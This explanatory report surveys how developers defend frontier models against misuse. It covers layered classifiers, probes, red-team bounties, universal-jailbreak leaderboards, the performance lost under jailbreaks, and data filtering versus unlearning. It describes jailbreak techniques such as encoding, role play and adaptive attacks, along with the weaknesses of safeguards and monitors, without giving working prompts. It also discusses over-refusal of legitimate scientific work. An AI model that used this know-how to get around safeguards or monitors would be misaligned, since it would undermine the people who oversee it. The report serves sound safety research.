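OpenAI relies on safeguards to control the risks of GPT-5.6, a family of three models released in July 2026. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, one level below the top of its scale, and explains why it considers their safeguards good enough for a public release. The most capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, has the most layers of safeguards.

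### One request, layer by layer

A user who asks Sol why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing could be a vaccine researcher or someone trying to make a weapon. OpenAI restricts this kind of help for ordinary users.

Fast classifiers check only whether the conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, so a researcher and a weapon-maker both trigger them. The system then passes the conversation to a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This model classifies the answer by threat category, if any, and blocks high-risk answers.

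Sol may also refuse because of its refusal training. OpenAI trains refusals separately from the classifiers so that the layers are less likely to share weaknesses. If Sol begins to answer, activation classifiers read its internal state. When the activations suggest harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check decides whether to block the answer or let it continue.

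OpenAI can act against an account even after an answer gets past the safeguards. Automated systems look for patterns across conversations, such as repeated requests for practical help with a dangerous process. The company can then watch the account more closely, restrict it or ban it. Businesses that build products on GPT-5.6 can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI restrict one person without cutting off the whole product.

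| Layer | Information it uses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The conversation so far | Kinds of request that the training did not cover |
| Topic classifier | The subject of the conversation | The user's purpose |
| Activation classifier | The model's internal state as it writes | Harmful content that produces unfamiliar activations |
| Safety reasoner | The text of the prompt and the answer | Conversations that the faster classifiers did not pass on |
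| Account monitoring | One user's behaviour over time | Links between accounts, and the harm from answers already given |

None of these layers can establish whether a user is telling the truth about their work.

OpenAI tested the classifiers and the safety reasoner together on difficult cases, some from real traffic and some synthetic. They caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. For biology, the system caught 87.7% at the prompt and 89.7% at the answer. If the overall figure counts cases caught at either point, and misses at the two points were independent, the system would catch

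1 − (1 − 0.877)(1 − 0.897) = 98.7%

The same calculation for cybersecurity gives 94.9%. Both actual figures are lower, which suggests that a case missed at the prompt is often missed at the answer too. A developer therefore can't calculate the strength of a layered system by multiplying the failure rates of its parts.

OpenAI worries more about sustained help than about a single harmful answer, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If safeguards missed 20% of harmful requests at random, an attacker would get ten in a row past them only about once in ten million tries. But the misses aren't random when the attacker has a universal jailbreak, which works across many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. Developers and outside testers therefore concentrate on finding universal jailbreaks, usually through red-teaming, in which people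 attack a system to expose its weaknesses.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how much its classifiers cost to run and how well they resist attack. It trains them on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about what content to allow and block. The original 2025 version added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper successor that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

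The older system used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. The answer classifier did not receive the prompt, so it had no context for an instruction such as "heat it for ten minutes". The team replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer in the context of the prompt as the model writes it. This classifier used a larger model to check answers, so it needed about 50% more compute than the older pair.

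To reduce the cost, the team put a cheaper classifier in front. It screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the stronger classifier, which decides whether to block them. Since a false alarm at this point leads to a second check instead of a refusal, the cheap classifier can flag many harmless exchanges. If screening costs c<sub>1</sub> per exchange, the stronger check costs c<sub>2</sub> and a share f of exchanges goes on to it, the average cost is

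C = c<sub>1</sub> + f · c<sub>2</sub>

In the team's initial version, the screening model used about a third as much compute as the stronger classifier and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. Average compute was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of the stronger classifier alone, and screening used 77% of it.

The team then replaced the screening model with a probe, which reuses activations the protected model has already produced. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. On real traffic the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the stronger classifier, so the average computation fell to about 5.5% of what that classifier would need to check every exchange, roughly an eighth of what the previous version used.

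#### Teaching a probe when to raise the alarm

A probe has to classify an answer while the model is still writing it, but each exchange in its training data has only one label for the whole text. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful later, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm for that paragraph, which would cause false alarms.

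Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving more weight in training to the places where the probe's score is high. They averaged the score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm, and weighted each position t by

w<sub>t</sub> = exp(z̄<sub>t</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>s</sub> exp(z̄<sub>s</sub>/τ)

Here z̄<sub>t</sub> is the averaged score and τ controls how strongly the weighting is concentrated on high scores. The team used τ = 1. If three positions in a harmful exchange score −2, −1 and 3, their weights are 0.7%, 1.8% and 97.6%. Training then rewards the alarm at the third position and hardly penalises the low scores before it. In a harmless exchange, a high score is a false alarm, and the same weighting puts nearly all the penalty on it.

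When the probe passes an exchange on, the system combines both scores:

z = 0.55 z<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 z<sub>classifier</sub>

Combining the probe with the separate classifier worked better than using either alone on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges. The probe and classifier also ranked these exchanges less similarly than two separate classifiers did. Detectors that use different information are less likely to miss the same attacks, which addresses the weakness in OpenAI's recall figures.

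#### What the red-teamers found

Participants in a bounty programme tried to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the relevant detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Real traffic refused |
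|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then strong classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and strong classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No attack method got the system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. The system also used about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and nearly 29 times less than the older pair of classifiers.

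The evidence that the newest system is cheaper is much stronger than the evidence that it is safer. With so few vulnerabilities found, chance could explain much of the difference in safety. If the oldest and newest systems were equally easy to break, and each query were an independent attempt, the newest would still do at least this well about 15% of the time. The comparison is also imperfect because the systems protected different Claude models and the team changed the questions and rewards partway through.

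The claim about universal jailbreaks also depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues initially define one as a method that consistently works on a majority of questions in a domain. The single vulnerability in the final system worked on at least six of eight questions, so it appears to meet that definition, although it fell short of the stricter standard used for the headline result.

More skilled attackers also did better than the bounty participants. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks against the version with two separate classifiers in sequence, although they needed automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

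### The AI Security Leaderboard

Anthropic's results cover only its own models, whereas FAR.AI tested several developers' models with the same attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues estimated how much it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak for each model. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five domains: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosive; and cyber.

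The team assembled 67 components of known jailbreaks, most of them from public sources, which could form more than 100 million combinations. It tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer. To save money, it tried each combination on a few requests first and ran the full set of 360 only on those that did well. Three automated graders judged whether an answer complied, addressed the request and contained enough harmful detail.

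| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

A random search would succeed about once in 16 tries on Grok 4.5 and once in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the other two models, 1,000 failures show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations work. The cost shown for those two models is a statistical lower bound, and there may be no working combination. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that the dollar amounts measure how hard it is to search with FAR.AI's tools, not what a jailbreak would sell for.

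The effort needed to find a universal jailbreak depends heavily on the attacker. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert had not tailored the combinations to any model, and would probably have found more with further work. The two searches tended to succeed in the same domains, which suggests that experience helped the expert exploit existing weak points more often rather than find new ones.

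A developer can also strengthen the safeguards in one domain without improving the rest. The expert search found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in the newer Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, it found a similar number or more in Grok 4.5.

The counts are probably too low. Team members checked 600 responses by hand and found that the automated graders had counted only 2.3% of failed attempts as successes but had missed 23.6% of real successes, including 33% of those in biology. If the misses fell evenly across jailbreaks, a biology jailbreak that always worked would score only 67% and fail to meet the 75% bar. Some biology jailbreaks did pass, so the misses were not perfectly even, but others with true success rates just above 75% could have gone uncounted.

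This error is unlikely to explain the whole gap between hundreds of universal jailbreaks and none. The test settings also didn't favour the two stronger models, Fable 5 and Sol. Timm and colleagues screened them at a medium level of reasoning and the other two at a high level, and more reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak.

FAR.AI also published a minimal standard based on the same attacks. A model that fails it lacks defences that other developers already use, according to Timm and colleagues, but one that passes may still be insecure.

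### Why AISI broke a model that FAR.AI could not

GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations, but AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of its tests with OpenAI, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. This account comes from OpenAI, which has little reason to exaggerate the failures of its own safeguards.

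The difference in method could explain much of the disagreement. FAR.AI fixed each attack in advance and never adapted it to a model's responses. It left adaptive attacks for later because they cost too much to run on hundreds of candidates, although Timm and colleagues say they can be especially effective against the best-defended models. AISI and OpenAI instead worked in rounds. AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and AISI tested again.

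AISI also knew much more about the safeguards than FAR.AI did. OpenAI gave AISI the exact wording of the policies, the safety reasoner's written reasoning and immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged, while FAR.AI used the developers' APIs as an ordinary customer would. An outside attacker would probably need longer than AISI did, so "within hours" does not estimate how long Sol's safeguards would hold against a criminal. The extra access is still useful in testing because it helps testers find a weakness before an attacker with more time does.

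The tests also differed in their tasks. FAR.AI scored answers to direct requests in a chat, with at most a scripted follow-up. AISI's tests included tasks in which the model used tools and took many steps. A safeguard might block an explicit request for an attack plan but miss a harmful task in which most steps resemble ordinary security work.

Sol may have done better in FAR.AI's tests because OpenAI had already worked to fix the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported. OpenAI did this work before releasing the model on 9 July, and FAR.AI tested it in the week of 13 July. But AISI expected further testing to uncover similar jailbreaks, so the underlying weakness may remain.

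OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one let Sol complete 10.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, with the safeguards on, compared with 83.0% when the system did not block anything. OpenAI then reduced the 10.0% to zero for that jailbreak. The fix worked on a known attack, but it is much weaker evidence about new ones, and AISI succeeded with far less computing.

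The organisations don't share a definition of "universal". OpenAI uses the term for jailbreaks that work on many different prohibited requests, but sets no percentage. FAR.AI requires a success rate above 75% in one domain. A method that got answers to seven of Anthropic's eight questions would exceed 75%, but Anthropic could still correctly report that no method had got answers to all eight. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them between models.

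FAR.AI's test is therefore better evidence about attackers with little skill or money who combine known methods, and Sol is a much harder target for them than Grok 4.5. AISI's test is better evidence about experts who can adapt, and Sol's safeguards did not stop them. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI did. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which summarizes AISI's first two years of testing, reports that safeguards are improving but that every system AISI tested remains vulnerable to some form of bypass.

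### Blocking attacks and refusing legitimate work

A classifier scores how dangerous each exchange looks, and the system blocks any that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold stops more of these attacks but also blocks more harmless work. If the system blocked anything that looked even slightly dangerous, many legitimate users would lose access to help they need.

Because attacks are rare, even a very accurate classifier can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and compare two possible thresholds:

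| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of all blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| Lower | 95 | 500 | 16% |

The lower threshold stops 15 more harmful requests but also refuses 400 more harmless ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each attack could do and what the refused users needed. A developer may accept the extra refusals to block requests about biological weapons, but not to block requests about minor fraud.

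Anthropic's newest system refused 0.05% of real traffic in a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. This figure includes any attacks the system correctly stopped, so wrongful refusals made up at most 0.05% of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older system refused only 0.073%, and the improvement over that version is much smaller. The newest system also refused slightly more traffic than the version with two separate classifiers, which refused 0.036%.

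A low average refusal rate can also hide frequent refusals in a few professions. Most people never ask about viruses or software vulnerabilities, but biologists and security researchers may do so every day. When the Anthropic team set its probe and its separate classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. Developers should measure refusals among people who work in restricted fields as well as across all users.

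For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI strengthened the cybersecurity safeguards but made the model itself less cautious about biology. The cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI concedes that they can interfere with legitimate work, and lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. In one biology test, Sol did not refuse 98.9% of harmless advanced requests, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, but the share of safe responses to the most dangerous requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. OpenAI can accept this drop more easily because other layers check the answers.

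Tests that measure only resistance to attack can give high scores to overly cautious models. A model that refused every chemistry question would have no universal jailbreaks for chemistry on FAR.AI's measure, but chemists could not use it. Scale AI's FORTRESS leaderboard avoids this problem by reporting separate scores for potentially harmful answers and for refusals of harmless requests.

Better detectors can reduce both kinds of error, as the exchange classifier did by evaluating answers in context. Some requests remain ambiguous no matter how good the classifier is, because a vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker may ask the same question. For such cases, OpenAI gives vetted researchers and organisations looser limits on some work, but still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests.

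## Does a model lose performance when its safeguards are bypassed?

A model may answer badly when jailbroken, so a jailbreak can get past every safeguard and still be of little use to an attacker. Researchers call this loss of performance the jailbreak tax. Developers have relied on it when arguing that their models are safe to release.

According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a person without expertise would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon of mass destruction, so the company worries most about universal jailbreaks that leave the model's answers accurate and detailed. To measure the loss of detail, it counted the expected technical points in answers that red-teamers had obtained in a public challenge. Over eight questions, these answers contained about 69% as many points as answers from a model without safeguards.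 But the red-teamers might have got more detail if they had kept trying. They could move on once an answer passed, and on six of the eight questions their average score was within 0.2 points of the pass mark.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) mainly argues that highly effective universal jailbreaks are rarely available to the public. It counts lost performance as a further reduction in risk, because in limited tests most of the jailbreaks known to Anthropic seemed to make the model less capable.

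### The first measurements

The loss in performance is hard to measure on dangerous questions. Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, and outsiders usually can't compare the model with a version that has no safeguards. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) proposed two ways to separate a model's ability from its willingness to answer. Researchers can apply jailbreaks to forbidden questions and test a model that never refuses, or apply them to harmless questions and test an ordinary model. With both methods, jailbreaks that made a safeguarded model more willing to answer also made answers worse.

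In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse either maths problems or multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and checked the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's own safeguards and reworded maths problems about everyday objects to mention bombs or drugs. As a control, they also reworded the same problems to mention unicorns or magic potions, and kept only those that the model still solved.

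Let B be the share of questions that the model got right before it learned to refuse, and J its share of right answers among the questions it answered under the jailbreak. The tax is

(B − J) / B

The performance loss ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The worst losses came from attacks in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. Under one of these, the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 91% of its accuracy on GSM8K, which would reduce its normal score of 93.9% to about 8%. The largest loss on Claude 3.5 Haiku was 26%. Simply telling a model to ignore an instruction to refuse caused no loss, so the refusals had not damaged the underlying ability.

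A jailbroken answer can also look convincing when it is wrong. In one example, the model wrote a detailed solution to a problem about two workers' pay but misplaced some of the raises and got 7 instead of 20. An attacker who couldn't solve the problem would have had trouble noticing the error.

Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that the performance loss shrank as models grew from 8 to 405 billion weights, or that it was larger on harder maths problems. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found large losses in a more capable model, Claude Opus 4. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one jailbreak and to 49% with another. Because the two losses differed so much, the team warned that attackers could probably find jailbreaks that preserved more of the model's ability.

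### Five Claude models and 28 jailbreaks

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reported much smaller losses in newer models. They collected 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced red-teamers. Nineteen disguise text in some kind of code, and the other nine use role play, injected instructions and similar methods. They tested five Claude models with these jailbreaks on five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. They ran the strongest model, Opus 4.6, both at standard settings and at maximum thinking effort.

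For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of prompting the model, such as telling it to reason at length or to criticise its first answer, and kept the best score. The baseline, B, was the best of the same ten without a jailbreak. With J for the jailbroken score,

relative loss = (B − J) / B

Here J covers every question in the test, so unanswered questions count as wrong. On GPQA Diamond, Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, scored 64.6% at baseline and averaged 39.1% under the jailbreaks. That is an absolute loss of 25.5 percentage points and a relative loss of 39.5% (25.5/64.6).

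| Test | Haiku 4.5, baseline → jailbroken | Relative loss | Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, baseline → jailbroken | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 64.6 → 39.1 | 39.5% | 92.4 → 87.3 | 5.5% |
| WMDP Bio, biosecurity knowledge | 82.2 → 55.1 | 33.0% | 89.9 → 87.8 | 2.3% |
| VCT, virology | 47.9 → 32.7 | 31.7% | 71.9 → 67.4 | 6.3% |
| ProtocolQA, laboratory protocols | 53.7 → 37.5 | 30.2% | 66.7 → 66.7 | 0% |
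| CloningScenarios, molecular cloning | 57.6 → 39.7 | 31.1% | 97.0 → 73.2 | 24.5% |
| Average | | 33.1% | | 7.7% |

The average absolute losses were 20.4 points for Haiku 4.5 and 7.1 points for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking. These are smaller than the relative losses because they measure the drop against a perfect score, not the model's own baseline. The other models fell in between, with relative losses, averaged the same way, of 24% for Sonnet 4, 19% for Sonnet 4.5, 12% for Opus 4.5 and 11% for Opus 4.6 at standard settings.

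Nearly two thirds of the remaining loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking comes from CloningScenarios. Its average loss on the other four tests was only 3.5%. On CloningScenarios, maximum thinking raised the model's baseline from 75.8% to 97.0% but raised its jailbroken score only from 62.7% to 73.2%, so the relative loss grew even though an attacker would have got better answers.

An attacker cares about how good the answers are, not how much the jailbreak degraded them. On every test, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking scored higher under the jailbreaks than Sonnet 4.5 did without them.

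### Why some jailbreaks cost more than others

Much of the difference between weak and strong models comes from their ability to read codes. In GPQA Diamond transcripts from three models, successful decoding correlated strongly with accuracy (0.79). Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks without a code generally reduced performance by less than 10% in models stronger than Haiku 4.5.

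Nikolić and colleagues may have seen no benefit from larger models because the attacks that reduced performance most used a language model to rewrite the request. They told that model to leave the question itself unchanged, but it may still have made the question less clear, and even a strong model can't restore missing information. Encoding a request reduces performance little once a model can read the code. None of the 28 jailbreaks in the newer study needs a language model to rewrite the request, so the average losses in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

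Jailbreaks that add more text to the prompt also tend to reduce performance more. Zhu and colleagues ranked the jailbreaks by how many tokens they added and by how much performance the model lost, and found a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean identical order. The pattern held separately for jailbreaks with and without codes. They also used perplexity to measure how unusual the text was, and found no significant correlation with performance loss, even after allowing for length. The amount of added text therefore seems to matter more than how unusual it is.

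Models lost more performance on questions that require reasoning than on questions that mainly require recall. To estimate how much reasoning a test needs, the team compared models' baseline scores from answering directly to their best scores. The next table adds the amount of text and the average loss across all models and settings.

| Test | Gain from reasoning (points) | Median tokens added by a jailbreak | Average relative loss |
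|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 6.8 | 1,297 | 11.6% |
| WMDP Bio | 1.1 | 1,326 | 12.0% |
| VCT | 7.5 | 2,054 | 19.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.7 | 2,226 | 21.8% |
| CloningScenarios | 17.2 | 15,837 | 24.6% |

Ranking the five tests by amount of added text gives the same order as ranking them by performance loss, so the length of the added text explains the differences between tests at least as well as reasoning does. Five tests are too few to separate the two explanations, and Zhu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and performance loss only suggestive.

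They conjecture, but did not test, that handling a complex jailbreak uses capacity the model needs for reasoning, and that small mistakes then build up from step to step. They also cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who found a different problem. Models could translate a code accurately but reasoned badly when they had to write their reasoning in it.

### Larger losses on longer tasks

Losses were much larger in a preliminary test with an AI agent. The team tested a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training on 30 open-ended biology tasks, in which it used tools and delegated work to other agents. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks reduced this score by 40.0% on average, to about 35%, whereas the model's losses on the question sets were 8% to 15%. The least damaging jailbreak reduced the score by 1.7% and the most damaging by 75.6%.

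If mistakes build up, small losses at each step could produce a drop of this size. Suppose a task has ten steps and all of them must succeed. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 60%, of such tasks. If a jailbreak lowers its success rate per step to 90%, the model completes 35%, a relative loss of 42%.

The 40% figure could understate or overstate the loss. Without intervention, the agent decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain text, which a monitor could read. The researchers tried to keep it working in code throughout, but it did so in only 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the code. It might have lost more performance if it had fully complied. But a skilled attacker might adapt the jailbreaks better and lose less.

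### How far to trust the small losses

Zhu and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, but they expect the trend to hold for other developers' models. They also assume that performance losses on harmless biology questions resemble losses on the dangerous requests that many of the jailbreaks were designed for.

Multiple-choice tests can understate a loss, because a model that can't understand a question with four options will guess right a quarter of the time. On WMDP Bio, subtracting 25 points for guessing from both scores would raise Haiku 4.5's relative loss from 33% to 47%. It would raise Opus 4.6's loss at maximum thinking only from 2.3% to 3.2%. In five of the ten prompting methods, the model also received the answer options in plain text in a second message. An attacker who has to hide the subject from a classifier may not be able to send such a message.

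Choosing the best of ten methods also favours the attacker, because the team knew the right answers when it chose and an attacker usually would not. With any single method, jailbroken scores would have been several points lower in most cases. The baseline had the same advantage, so the effect on relative loss is probably smaller.

The average over 28 jailbreaks is also a poor guide to how much performance a successful attacker would lose, because most of those jailbreaks fail against Anthropic's current classifiers. One automated attack nearly always got past the classifiers and reduced the protected models' performance by less than 5%. In a further test, its more evasive versions caused no greater loss.

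### Lost performance in safety cases

Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on lost performance in safety cases. They say a developer should test the specific combination of model, jailbreak and task before assuming that a jailbroken model would help an attacker less. Their advice is stricter than the reasoning in Anthropic's *Risk Report* three months earlier, although Anthropic treated lost performance there only as an extra protection.

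The study's weaknesses don't undermine this advice. Some suggest that the true losses are larger than 7.7%, but an attacker would look for the working jailbreak that reduces performance least, not an average one. Jailbreaks may still greatly reduce performance on long tasks, but one preliminary experiment is too little evidence for a safety case.

The results also affect which jailbreaks a developer should fix first. Anthropic gives priority to those that preserve performance, but a code that reduced an older model's performance may barely affect its successor's. A developer that sets priorities this way would have to retest known jailbreaks on each more capable model it releases.

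## Can a dangerous capability be removed, or opened only to approved users?

A jailbreak cannot bring out knowledge that a model doesn't have. Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, or try to remove it from a finished model through further training, which is called unlearning. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, filtering resisted efforts to restore the knowledge much better than unlearning did. But a model without the knowledge is also less useful to vaccine researchers and security staff, so several teams have designed models with restricted abilities that only approved users can switch on.

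### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text that left out biology that could help someone make a weapon. To avoid working with dangerous facts, they used WMDP-Bio, which tests fairly harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

The filter began with a list of technical terms taken from biology papers. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed. The strict version discarded all the others. In the last stage of pre-training, a looser version sent those documents to a small classifier, which kept the ones that looked harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the team found no loss of ability on subjects outside biology.

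WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test, and always picking the longest answer scores 46%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. So the team also had the models rate each answer without seeing the others. In this format, the filtered models did about as well as chance.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only after pre-training.

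The team also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, a milder test that helps distinguish absent knowledge from hidden knowledge. This training quickly undid circuit breaking, the method that disrupts a model's activations on chosen subjects. The articles are unlikely to have taught specialist virology, so the circuit-broken models had probably kept that knowledge in their weights. The filtered models' scores did not change.

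Ten thousand steps is still a modest amount of training. Each attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, so an attacker could cheaply train for longer. Good training material may be harder to get. The attack used about 24,000 documents from the WMDP project, whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble.

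Filtering seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers have found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, but that a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or to attempt a harmful request. So a developer that filters its data would still need refusal training.

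### Unlearning and its reversal

Unlearning costs much less than filtering and retraining because the developer can start from a finished model. In their study that tested altered weights and activations, Che and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on an eight-billion-weight Llama model. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for four of the methods as percentages. The last column gives the score on MT-Bench, a test of longer written answers, as a percentage of the maximum.

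| Model | Normal use | Best input method | Best change to activations or weights | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70 | 75 | 71 | 78 |
| Representation rerouting, a form of circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 76 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 76 |
| Random misdirection | 26 | 34 | 57 | 68 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 | 12 |

Seven of the eight methods looked successful in normal use, but the models then recovered to between 57% and 71%, more than the longest-answer trick could explain. The exception, Tamper Attack Resistance, had damaged the model so badly that it struggled to write fluently. As few as 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo leading methods.

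Che and colleagues measured this trade-off with an unlearning score. If K is the model's score on the unwanted knowledge and G its general ability, with K′ and G′ the values after unlearning, then

U = [(K − K′) − (G − G′)] / (K − K<sub>chance</sub>)

A method scores 1 if it reduces unwanted knowledge (K) to chance without lowering other performance (G). Representation rerouting lowered K from 0.70 to 0.26 and G from about 0.65 to 0.64, so it scored (0.44 − 0.01)/(0.70 − 0.25), or 0.96. Tamper Attack Resistance lowered K by 0.42 but G by 0.38, so it scored 0.09. The score does not measure resistance to fine-tuning, and the highest-ranked method was among those that fine-tuning could reverse.

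Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, explain why low scores in normal use give so little protection. Unlearning makes certain answers improbable at the model's current weights, but it usually does nothing to limit how the weights will respond to new training. Suppose S measures the forbidden ability, g is the gradient of the attacker's training loss and η is the size of one training step. To a first approximation, the step changes the ability by

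ΔS ≈ −η ∇S · g

Two models can have the same low S and still learn at very different speeds, because ∇S and g can differ.

The team tested this on a Qwen model with two billion weights, using facts about 20 authors that the model had not previously been trained on. They used several unlearning methods to suppress one set of facts, then fine-tuned the model on other facts about the same authors. A score for how much of the new material the model could reproduce rose from 0.112 to 0.326 with one method and from 0.032 to 0.257 with another. The model had not known these facts before, so the results measure how easily it learns, not whether it had kept hidden knowledge.

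Li and colleagues propose gradient sealing for models whose weights the developer will publish. Many units in a neural network compute a = φ(z), where φ is almost flat when z is far below zero. Fine-tuning changes the weights feeding such a unit in proportion to the slope φ′(z), so it barely changes them when z is in that range. The team first trains a disposable copy on sample material to see which units react, then trains the original so that forbidden subjects push z well below zero in those units.

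Li and colleagues report that this method resisted later fine-tuning better than existing unlearning methods. But in a preliminary experiment, blocking all learning through the most reactive 10% of units reduced the gain from fine-tuning by only 24%, so the model could still learn most of the material through the other units.

### Supplied text as a key

Supplied text can be a key to facts that filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and asked them with and without the abstract. Their filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read. A search tool that finds the right document could have the same effect.

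Circuit breaking reduced this risk by making the models worse at using such passages. Models with both circuit breaking and filtering also resisted several other attacks better than models with only one of these protections. None of the combinations withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right document may not need the model's help. This is convincing when one abstract answers the question, but less so when a project requires finding, understanding and connecting many papers, which a capable agent could do for a novice. The experiment did not test such projects.

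A company can also use this gap to control access. As O'Brien and colleagues suggest, it could filter specialist knowledge out of its model, keep that knowledge in a separate database and connect the database only for trusted users. This would work only if other users could not supply the same documents themselves. If the work depends on skills that are hard to look up, approved users would also get less help than they would from a model trained on the subject.

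### Three models with built-in access

Three designs from 2026 put the restricted ability inside the model and separate it from the rest. They differ in what an approved user receives and in who can safely hold the weights.

| Design | How access works | Largest model tested | Who can hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | The provider switches on a module for each permitted subject | 5 billion weights | Anyone, if the provider first deletes the restricted modules |
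| Tiered model | The user applies a secret key that rearranges some weights | 650 million weights | Anyone, if the key stays secret and the lock holds |
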